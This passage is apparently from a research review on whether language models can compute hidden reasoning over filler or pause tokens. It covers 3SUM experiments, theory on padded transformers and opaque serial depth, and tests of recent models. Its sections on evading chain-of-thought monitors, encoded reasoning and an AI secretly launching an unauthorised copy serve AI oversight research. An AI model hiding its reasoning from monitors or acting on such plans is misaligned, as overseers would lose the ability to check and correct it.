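With pauses in both stages, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 18 points on a reading-comprehension test and by 8 points on a test of common sense, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Pretraining with pauses helped on only two tasks when no pauses were used afterwards, so most of the benefit must have come from computation over the pauses at test time. Goyal and colleagues found no gain when they gave 10 or 50 ordinary full stops to a model trained without pauses, and Lanham and colleagues had found none with ellipses. Goyal and colleagues conjectured that standard pretraining biases models towards quick computation.

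More pauses did not always help. On grade-school mathematics, 10 pauses worked best, and the gain disappeared with 50. Goyal and colleagues reported the better of the two settings for each task, which slightly favours the pause-trained models. The smaller model improved on six tasks and the larger one on eight. This surprised them, since a small model might seem to need extra capacity more. They suggested that it may lack the capacity to use the added positions.

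These experiments extend the case to ordinary language tasks, but they are weaker evidence about hidden computation than about accuracy, because Goyal and colleagues did not examine what the models computed at the pauses. A pause token is also something a developer adds to the vocabulary and trains the model to use, so the developer would expect to see it.

### A problem that dots can solve

Pfau and colleagues kept the standard transformer and next-token prediction task. They looked for a problem that a small model could learn to answer after a row of dots but not immediately.

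Their main problem, 3SUM, gives the model a list of items, each made up of a few digits. The question is whether any three different items add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum and carrying nothing. Take this list of four two-digit items:

A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27

Items B, C and D solve it. Their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both sums count as 0, so the answer is "True".

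One way to find this triple is to add every pair, then look for a third item that brings the total to 00.

| Pair | Sum | Item needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The same triple turns up three times, once for each pair within it. With four items, checking the four possible triples directly would be quicker, but a list of 12 items has 220 triples and only 66 pairs. Summing pairs first also suits a transformer, because a layer of attention compares positions two at a time and cannot directly test three items together. Once one position contains the sum of two items, comparing it with a third item is an ordinary pairwise comparison.

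A model can carry out this method over six dots, one for each pair. The dots are identical, but each dot's position can determine which pair it handles. In one layer, the fourth dot attends to B and C, and its activations encode 83. In the next layer, it attends to the whole list and finds that 27 completes the sum. In the same two layers, the first dot computes 11 and finds no match. The answer position then attends to all six dots and produces "True" if any of them has found a match.

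The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at any other dot, so all six computations can happen at the same time, and the model never has to write down a sum to use it later. The visible text is six dots whether the answer is true or false.

### What the trained models did

Pfau and colleagues tested this on a scaled-down Llama, Meta's open model, with 34 million parameters, 4 layers and random starting weights. They trained it on 10 million examples. Half the examples contained the pair sums written out as a chain of thought, and the other half had dots in their place. They then tested the model on 2,000 new problems with dots only. For comparison, they trained models to answer immediately, with 25 passes through the data instead of 5.

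With six items of three digits each, the models learned 3SUM with or without dots. As the lists grew longer, the models without dots fell behind. At 12 items they reached 66% accuracy, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, while the models with dots reached 100%.

More digits per item had a similar effect. With eight items, a gap appeared only when each item had at least six digits, but with ten items, three digits were enough. Pfau and colleagues wrongly inferred that adding whole numbers would be too simple for large models to benefit from filler. Baherwani and colleagues later found gains on arithmetic in several large models.

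The failure without dots shows only that training did not find a solution, not that four layers are too few for 3SUM. One theoretical estimate implies that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items, although Pfau and colleagues call that bound unrealistic. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) later reported a similar gap on parity, the simpler problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Whether the obstacle is capacity or training matters little for faithfulness, because in both cases a model answers correctly after text that contains nothing about the solution.

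The second problem, 2SUM-Transform, is to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A small transformer can normally do this without extra tokens, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list. They shifted every digit using one of ten sets of shifts, and identified the set only in the last token of the question. The model cannot recover the real numbers before that token, so if it must answer immediately, it has almost no positions left in which to do so.

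| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| None | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler tokens recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from a chain of thought. The figures are the best of five runs for each type of data, because the runs varied widely. The 78.7% reached without intermediate tokens is only 3.7 points above the 75% that models reached early in training by learning little more than how common each answer is.

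The filler in this problem was a copy of the disguised numbers with dots in between, to imitate a model repeating a question before answering it. It contained no intermediate results, whereas the chain of thought gave the real numbers. This matters to the wider argument because a repeated question looks more natural than a row of dots. Pfau and colleagues argue that any string could serve, even "Lorem ipsum", if producing it takes little enough computation to leave spare capacity.

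### Testing whether the work happens at the dots

Higher accuracy with dots does not by itself show where the computation takes place, so Pfau and colleagues tested a model they had trained on 3SUM with 14 items and 184 dots. They froze all but the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. If the dots held nothing useful, removing some should not have affected accuracy.

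Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. This fits the method described above. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, about half the number of dots, so a model that adds up each pair once should need only about half of them.

A retrained layer can learn to do some of the computation itself, which would make the frozen activations look more useful than they are. Pfau and colleagues therefore ran a control on an easier version of the problem, with ten items of one digit, which models can solve without filler. They again trained a model with dots and retrained its last layer, and it reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. Models thus needed the dots only on the harder problem, which they could not answer at once.

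The test shows that activations at the dots contain information the answer depends on, but not that the model follows the pair-by-pair method exactly. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the steps themselves in a model of the same size and design. He used the logit lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into the tokens it most resembles. In the first two layers, activations at the dots mostly resembled numbers from the written solution. The dot began to replace these numbers as the closest match in the third layer and was usually the closest match in the fourth, where a number from the solution often came second.

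Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the computation in its early layers and then overwrites it with a dot. But half of the training examples contained written solutions, so the second-ranked token may only be what the model would have written in such an example. The lists also had only seven items, so the model may not have needed the dots at all.

Bharadwaj also made the model write its second-ranked token wherever it would have written a dot, and it still answered correctly. But each of those tokens became part of the input, so after the first few, the model was continuing a written solution, as it was trained to do. The recovered text may therefore not match what the model would have computed over dots.

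### Why most training does not teach it

The most reassuring result in Pfau and colleagues' paper is that their models learned to use dots only when the training data also contained a particular kind of written solution. These solutions listed the pair sums in a fixed order, and no sum depended on an earlier one. To predict them, a model has to learn to compute each pair sum at its own place in the sequence, and it can then do the same when that place holds a dot.

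When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with 14 items of three digits, accuracy stayed near 71% in all three runs, no better than answering at once. Training on written solutions gives a model feedback on each intermediate result, but training on dots does not, because the correct next token is another dot whatever the model has computed. The only useful feedback comes from the final "True" or "False".

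They then tried written solutions closer to the way people reason, in which the result of one step determines the next. Take the list A = 15, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13. The first step is to find triples whose first digits add up to 0 modulo 10. A, B and C pass, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, so the solution moves on to their second digits. These add up to 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which is 2 modulo 10, so the triple fails. B, C and D pass on both digits, so the answer is "True". The other two triples fail on the first digit and are left out of the solution.

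In this method, the model needs the earlier result to determine what to compute next. Pfau and colleagues mixed such solutions with examples that used dots, and in eight of nine runs the models did no better with dots than without intermediate tokens. The ninth run, on ten items, scored above 95%, but that model reached 93.0% with a tenth of its dots, so it was hardly using them.

Most written reasoning is step-by-step in this way. If the result carries over to large models, training on ordinary worked solutions alone should not teach a model to compute over filler. Hidden computation would then require unusual training data, which a developer could look for and leave out.

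Later work on a different training method makes this less reassuring. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to follow a simple machine through 15 to 25 changes of state, where each state depends on the one before. The models learned the task when trained to write out each state, but not when trained to give the final state directly. After the written states were gradually removed during training, many models learned to give the correct final state without writing any of the states before it. On problems unlike those in training, these models did much worse than the ones that wrote out each state.

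*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why removing steps gradually can work. A transformer does not learn some computations from questions and answers alone, even though it could perform them, and the written steps help it learn them. Neither paper's result depends on filler, so both concern hidden computation in general. They show that step-by-step demonstrations can teach a model to work without writing the steps, if the steps are removed slowly enough. Developers also have a reason to shorten what models write, since shorter outputs are cheaper to serve, as Baherwani and colleagues point out.

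Baherwani and colleagues tried to directly teach a large model, Qwen3 235B, to use filler. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training favours those that succeed. The model wrote its own filler before each answer, and training rewarded only correct answers. Its filler soon strongly favoured certain words. On multiplication problems, it settled on NATO alphabet words and the names of colours and fruits after about 30 training steps.

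The preferences had little effect on accuracy. On multiplication, filler raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.07 percentage points. Training made the model better at the task, but filler no longer helped at test time. Finetuning on examples with filler also failed in every configuration tested. These results closely parallel those from the small models trained on dots alone, but they come from one model, which had gained from filler in only a few settings to begin with.

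### Two conditions for large models

Pfau and colleagues would expect large models to learn to use filler tokens from ordinary training under two conditions. Natural language would have to contain problems that a model can split into parts and solve in parallel, as well as demonstrations of such solutions for models to learn from.

The first condition is plausible. Adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, requires recalling two numbers, and neither recall depends on the other. The second condition is harder to judge. A table of distances between cities has independent entries, but it is unclear how much text of this kind a model would need, or whether it would learn from such text to use dots.

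Brauer and colleagues found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had begun to benefit from filler without special training for it. This does not confirm that both conditions hold, because Pfau and colleagues offered them as sufficient for filler use to emerge, and it could also emerge in other ways.

One possible explanation is pre-caching, in which a model prepares for later words in advance. Wu, Morris and Levine found more of it in larger models. A model that learned from ordinary text to prepare during easily predicted words might do the same during a row of dots, even if its training data included no parallel solutions. No experiment has yet distinguished this explanation from the one Pfau and colleagues proposed.

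The ability to compute over filler may be narrow if large models learned it from special kinds of text. If they learned it from ordinary prose, they may also do unrelated work while writing ordinary prose, including their own reasoning. But predicting most words takes more computation than predicting another dot, so success with dots cannot show how much hidden work a model could do while writing a readable chain of thought.

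## The case that hidden computation is limited by the architecture

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this difference. They argue that a hard task needs working memory to hold intermediate results for later reasoning. Since only a sampled token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, any long enough sequence of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought.

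A model may reason in writing because it cannot do the task any other way, or just because it tends to. DeepSeek V3 gets about a fifth of the atomic-number sums right without written steps, so if it writes out the steps for the sums it can do without them, it does so by habit. Training can weaken a habit, for example by penalising long answers. Written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it, because a model that hid its reasoning would then fail at the task.

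Korbak and colleagues combine this with a claim about language in what they call the externalized reasoning property. It holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand it. The need for working memory comes from the architecture, while the readability comes from training, since models learn from human text and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. Filler tokens threaten the claim about working memory, because if dots could serve that purpose, a model could do a hard task without writing anything useful.

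### Constant-depth circuits

Theorists study what a transformer can do in one pass by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that takes bits as input and has no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

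A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. In the class AC⁰, the depth stays constant, while the number of gates may grow polynomially, for example as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. A TC⁰ circuit therefore solves a problem in a fixed number of rounds of parallel counting.

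Parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. For the string 1011, four threshold gates in the first round test whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones, and output 1, 1, 1 and 0. The second round alternately adds and subtracts these results. Since 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, the number of ones is odd. A string of a million bits needs a million gates in the first round, but still only two rounds.

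Following a sequence of shuffles seems to be different. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a list gives $n$ shuffles, each of which rearranges them in one of the 60 ways that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called A₅. The task is to find the final arrangement of the cups. Counting how often each shuffle occurs doesn't solve it, because the order of the shuffles matters. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length, which would put the task outside TC⁰.

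A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because its number of layers is fixed, regardless of the text's length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. With a chain of thought of unlimited length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

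### What padding adds in theory

Theorists usually call filler "padding". Pfau and colleagues had observed that padding cannot take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC⁰, but left open whether padded transformers could solve every problem in that class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that they can, if the number of padding tokens can grow polynomially with input length.

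Their proof assigns each padding token one part of the computation, much as each dot could handle one pair in 3SUM. Every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, such as "there are three different positions whose items add up to zero". For an input of $n$ items, a formula with $k$ variables gets $n^k$ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at all of these tokens at once, using attention to count the assignments for which a condition holds. The method is general but inefficient, since for 12 items and three variables it would use 1,728 tokens, although there are only 66 pairs to check.

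Filler adds width but not depth, in the sense that more padding lets a model handle formulas with more variables, while more deeply nested formulas need more layers.

The theorem applies to an idealised transformer. It attends only to the best-scoring positions and averages any ties, it can pick out individual values before normalising them, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that ordinary softmax attention and wider models give the same complexity class. Precision does matter, because padded transformers of fixed precision reach only AC⁰.

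London and Kanade proved that at fixed precision, pause tokens strictly enlarge the set of functions a constant-depth transformer can compute. Without pause tokens, the total work in one pass is at most some fixed power of $n$, and some functions in AC⁰ need circuits whose size grows faster than that. With polynomially many pause tokens, the transformer can compute every function in AC⁰.

This proof lets the designer choose a separate model for each input length. If one simple procedure has to generate all the models, the separation holds only between models of the same depth, and it needs a number of pause tokens that grows faster than any polynomial. The paper also shows that models with pause tokens compute exactly the functions in TC⁰ at logarithmic precision, but it can't prove that the pause tokens are necessary, because too little is known about what TC⁰ circuits cannot do.

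London and Kanade also proved that adding pause tokens cannot always replace adding layers. For any number of layers, there is a larger number at which fixed-precision transformers can solve problems that the shallower ones cannot, even when both can use any polynomial number of pause tokens.

These theorems all concern which weights exist, and they don't show that training would find them. For example, in London and Kanade's own experiment, two-layer models never did better than chance at parity when trained only on the final answer. The models with pause tokens learned the task when each pause token had a training label giving the output of one threshold gate. The amounts of padding in the theorems are also much larger than in practice. For an input of 1,000 tokens, $n^2$ is a million and $n^3$ a billion, while experiments on large models typically use tens or hundreds of filler tokens.

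London and Kanade think the risk of deceptive reasoning over pause tokens is limited, partly because most training text shows reasoning as a sequence of dependent steps. Brauer and colleagues found uplift in models with no special training for filler, which weakens this part of the argument but does not affect the limit on depth.

### Erasing the chain of thought

The limit also applies to trained models, however they were trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. The paper proves that if a model's finished chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. For the cup task with long enough lists, the ceiling is about 1 in 60, the accuracy of a random guess, if the belief about TC⁰ is correct.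 The theorem doesn't require the original chain of thought to be readable or faithful, so it also covers one written in a private code.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the arrangement after every shuffle. The models answered correctly at every list length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced this chain of arrangements, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. But these models had learned to read the answer from a chain, so they might have failed without one even on an easier task.

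In a second, more informative experiment, He and colleagues trained models to work without a chain of thought, giving them the correct arrangement as a label at every position. Models with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. This supports the claim that one pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps. The limit also rose quickly with depth, nearly quadrupling each time the number of layers doubled. A deep model can therefore do a task outside TC⁰ in one pass if the task is short enough.

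They also gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters a version of the shuffle task, described in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the largest model answered 62% of four-step problems correctly. With filler instead, no model scored above 3% at any length. He and colleagues count this as agreement with the theorem, but the models did equally badly on a task that amounts to adding numbers on a 60-minute clock, which is in TC⁰ because order doesn't matter and counting is enough. Four steps of either task should also fit easily within dozens of layers. The Qwen3 result therefore shows what these models had learned to do without writing out their steps, but it is weak evidence about what their architecture prevents.

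### Counting the steps in one pass

TC⁰ describes how computation grows with the input, so it doesn't give a figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a measure that does, called opaque serial depth. They treat everything the model computes, including all the tokens it samples, as one circuit, and mark some points in it as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through an interpretable point. In an ordinary transformer, the tokens are the interpretable points, so the longest such chain is a single pass through the layers.

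Each operation may combine two numbers or apply a function to one. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. Suppose a unit in a small network multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a function to the sum. This takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

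Strictly, the depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, as long as the circuit's size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit rules out an enormous table that lists the answer to every possible input. Finding the smallest depth is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one suitable circuit, which gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, the bound on a text of $T$ tokens is

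$$D(T) = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

The bound is about 11,521 steps with 1,000 tokens ($\log_2 T = 9.97$) and about 11,541 with 2,000 ($\log_2 T = 10.97$). The extra thousand filler tokens thus raise the bound by 20 steps, or less than 0.2%. Even at the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the bound is only 11,662.

The 20 extra steps come from attention. A layer that attends to the whole text adds up contributions from every position, and doubling the number of positions adds one round of pairwise addition to each sum. The model can do much more work in parallel at the new positions, but the longest chain of dependent operations hardly changes.

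If the model instead wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it would make 1,000 passes of about 11,500 steps each. Every pass could start from the token the previous one produced, so the longest chain would have about 11.5 million steps. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the difference between 20 steps and 11.5 million.

### Why a fixed string passes nothing on

The definition counts every token as interpretable, including a dot. This makes no difference when a researcher types the dots into the prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. But if a developer tells the model to write 100 dots before answering, the model makes 100 passes, each ending in a sampled token. Under the definition, the chain of dependent operations then passes through 100 interpretable points, as it would in written reasoning.

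The dots themselves carry no information from one pass to the next, because each new pass receives the same dot whatever the question was. Information moves forward only through the activations at earlier dots, which feed only higher layers, so the longest chain of sequential computation the model can use is still about one pass deep.

A token can pass on information about the question only if it could differ when the question differs. Low token entropy doesn't rule this out. A model may give "74" a probability of 0.99 after "Tungsten is element", but the number still carries information to the next forward pass because a different element would have a different number. A required dot with the same probability carries none because it is the same for every question.

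If the model could choose between two kinds of dot, each dot could pass on one bit, and 100 dots could pass on 100. The dots would then form an encoded chain of thought. The formal definition would still treat these tokens as interpretable, although nobody could read them.

### Comparing architectures

What counts as interpretable therefore needs a more definite rule, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It calls a point in the computation "natural-language-rooted" if three conditions hold. First, the model learned to produce its outputs there through pretraining on material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Second, the model can produce only tokens that got their meaning this way at that point. Third, nobody has altered the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, such as encoded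 activations. The model's NLS depth ("natural-language-rooted node-separated depth") is the length of the longest chain of operations between such points.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they give a rough formula:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

The brackets around each logarithm mean rounding up. With 60 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, roughly the dimensions of DeepSeek V3, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 4,740 for 1,000 tokens and 4,800 for 2,000. These figures are lower than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues because Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step.

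None of the open-weight models with a written chain of thought that Sheffield and colleagues examined had an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token), so twice the depth went with about sixteen times as many active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep to this pattern. Developers have obtained longer chains of computation mainly by letting models write more.

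Latent reasoning, in which a model passes activations from step to step instead of text, would break this pattern. Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the top layer's vector back into the first layer in place of a sampled token. After 1,000 steps, the NLS depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times for each token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

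One looped design also shares the key-value cache between loops, so an early loop at one token can read what a late loop computed at the previous token. Its serial depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In such a model, filler tokens would add serial depth as well as width, so the argument that they cannot support long reasoning would no longer hold.

Outsiders cannot calculate the depth of closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They think greater depth might help explain why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Redwood Research, the AI safety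 organisation where most of them work, wants companies to publish how they would identify architectures that allow much more latent reasoning, and proposes opaque serial depth as the basic measure.

### Objections and replies

The bounds are loose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put Gemma 3 1B at 4,490 steps and Sheffield and colleagues put it at 1,954, but neither figure measures how many of those steps the model uses for anything like reasoning. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent open model, 12,200 steps come from repeatedly rescaling small groups of 16 numbers, which involves no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues accept that counting these steps is a flaw in their definition, but argue that such errors are small compared with the thousandfold increase that latent reasoning could bring. This is a good defence of using the measure to compare architectures, but finding out whether a given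 model can work out a given plan over a row of dots would require testing that model.

The choice of which points to treat as interpretable can affect the bound even more than the method of counting depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises all of it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, the model passes on the draft and a vector for each position. The bound on its depth is 608,016 if these vectors are opaque and 23,571 if they are interpretable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. Engels and colleagues favour 23,571, because the model did just as well on their benchmarks when they limited each vector to its eight most likely tokens. Sheffield and colleagues classify the model as deep, because pretraining did not give the vectors a clear meaning in human terms. They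 also doubt that methods for reading activations will work as well on larger models.

A more serious objection for faithfulness is that much of the reasoning worth worrying about may be shallow or parallel. When Llama switched its answer to B after a remark suggested B, it only had to pick up one letter from the prompt. A model could also compare many options in parallel and then write a justification for the one it selected. Neither needs a long chain of dependent steps, and filler tokens provide extra room for this kind of parallel work.

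Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more in their activations. Sheffield and colleagues reply that some of the most feared actions, such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, seem to require the model to develop and revise a strategy over many steps. This is plausible, but they present it as a hope. Korbak and colleagues add that even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning. The architecture is therefore a better safeguard against long hidden plans than against hidden motives, because acting on a motive may take very little computation.

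Depth also doesn't measure whether people can still read a model's chain of thought after training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly encourage legible reasoning, and a chain of thought can turn into gibberish during training without raising the model's NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave legibility out because they want developers to be able to calculate depth before training begins. They also worry that a legibility requirement would encourage developers to train the text to look clean, which could make it less faithful.

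A separate check is to have another system paraphrase the reasoning after every step or every few steps. If the model still performs as well, it probably doesn't depend on a code hidden in the wording. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that models have so far struggled to evade monitors on tasks that need written reasoning, but that training a model to do so would probably succeed eventually.

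## Do current models compute over filler tokens?

A transformer's architecture limits how deep its computation over a row of dots can be, but it doesn't determine whether current models compute anything there. Better performance with dots isn't enough to show that they do, because adding dots also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to the question. The answer comes at a later position, the model spreads its attention over more tokens, and the layout may lead it to answer more carefully.

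Filler tokens may have a general effect that is much the same for any question, or the model may be using the filler positions to work on the question itself. Only the second would be hidden reasoning. It requires that the filler positions can attend to the question and that the answer depends on what their activations contain about it, whereas a general effect requires neither.

### Gains on four tasks

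Brauer and colleagues chose four tasks in which a model has to find at least one intermediate result before it can answer. The model has to recall that result in three of the tasks, but in the fourth the prompt contains everything it needs. A typical problem in the fourth task defines several made-up variables, including bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to work out cad (2 × 50 − 21 = 79) and then the answer (2 × 79 − 29 = 129). Some of the other variables serve only as distractions.

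The table compares accuracy without filler and with a favourable amount of it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
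| Equations | 2cad − 29, as above | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations nearly doubled with filler, and every length tested gave a significant gain. Kimi K2 received easier equations because it did worse on the original ones, so the two models' results on this task are not directly comparable. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts the model could state correctly when asked for them alone, so the errors come mostly from having to recall a fact and add to it in one go. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped by similar amounts, and very long filler lowered accuracy again.

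Scrambling the numbers or letters lowered performance on one-fact addition by about 10 points, more than half the gain. A scrambled sequence has as many positions as an ordered one, so the gain cannot depend only on the number of positions. A model may use more of its computation to predict a scrambled sequence, which leaves less for the question. The scrambled sequence may also distract the model.

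Not every large model benefits. Qwen 3 480B rose from 43% to 47% on letter position but gained nothing on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2, learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning. Brauer and colleagues turned this reasoning off by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. With filler dots, accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Evidently, a model trained to reason in text can still benefit from filler.

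Kimi K2.5 can also write its own filler. When told not to reason in words and shown examples with filler, it answered 28.7% of the equations correctly without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 927 of 1,300 replies that followed the required format. In most of the others, the model skipped the filler and answered immediately. If it tended to do this on harder problems, the figures overstate the gain, though some of the gain is probably real.

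### A survey of 13 models

Baherwani and colleagues tested more models on simpler tasks. The models had to multiply two four-digit numbers or work out an arithmetic expression with five to seven nested operations, after seeing ten solved examples. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. This table shows nine of the 13 models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
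|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
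| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Baherwani and colleagues call the margins 95% intervals, but their size matches a single standard error for 1,000 problems, so changes of two or three points in either direction may be noise. Several models still show clear gains on multiplication, but only a few closed models show them on arithmetic. None of the seven open-weight models gained on arithmetic.

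The asterisks mark models whose results may be distorted by selection. Some models write out their reasoning even when told to answer at once. Baherwani and colleagues discard those replies, but the problems that remain tend to be the easier ones. They can prevent the written-out reasoning by starting the model's reply with "Answer:". This is possible with Opus 4.5 but not with the marked models.

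On one arithmetic test, counting only the replies in which Opus 4.5 didn't reason would have roughly doubled the apparent gain from filler, from 11 points to 22. With filler, the model reasoned in 61% of its replies, and its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When Baherwani and colleagues started the reply for it, it almost never reasoned, and its accuracy was 57.0%. Its accuracy without filler was 45.8%. Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90% of its replies, so its apparent gain of 30 points on arithmetic is very weak evidence that filler helps.

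Whether filler helps depends on the task as well as the model. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations and nothing on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 shows the same contrast. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, its score on nested arithmetic rose only from 16.7% to 18.0%, a difference that could be chance. Greenblatt also reported that filler raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on easy competition problems.

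The number of dependent steps may be part of the reason. The equations take four, while a nested expression can take up to seven, and filler adds no layers to perform them in. But Opus 4.5 does improve with filler on nested expressions, and neither Brauer and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues compare shorter chains with longer ones on the same task.

The kind of filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random tokens. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none hurt it. For Qwen3 235B on multiplication, the ranking depended on whether the prompt included solved examples. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered its accuracy with no examples but raised it with ten. The kinds that helped most without examples tended to do worst with them. This reversal is hard to explain if filler only gives the model room to compute.

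In a separate test, filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden instruction alongside multiplication without losing accuracy on the multiplication itself.

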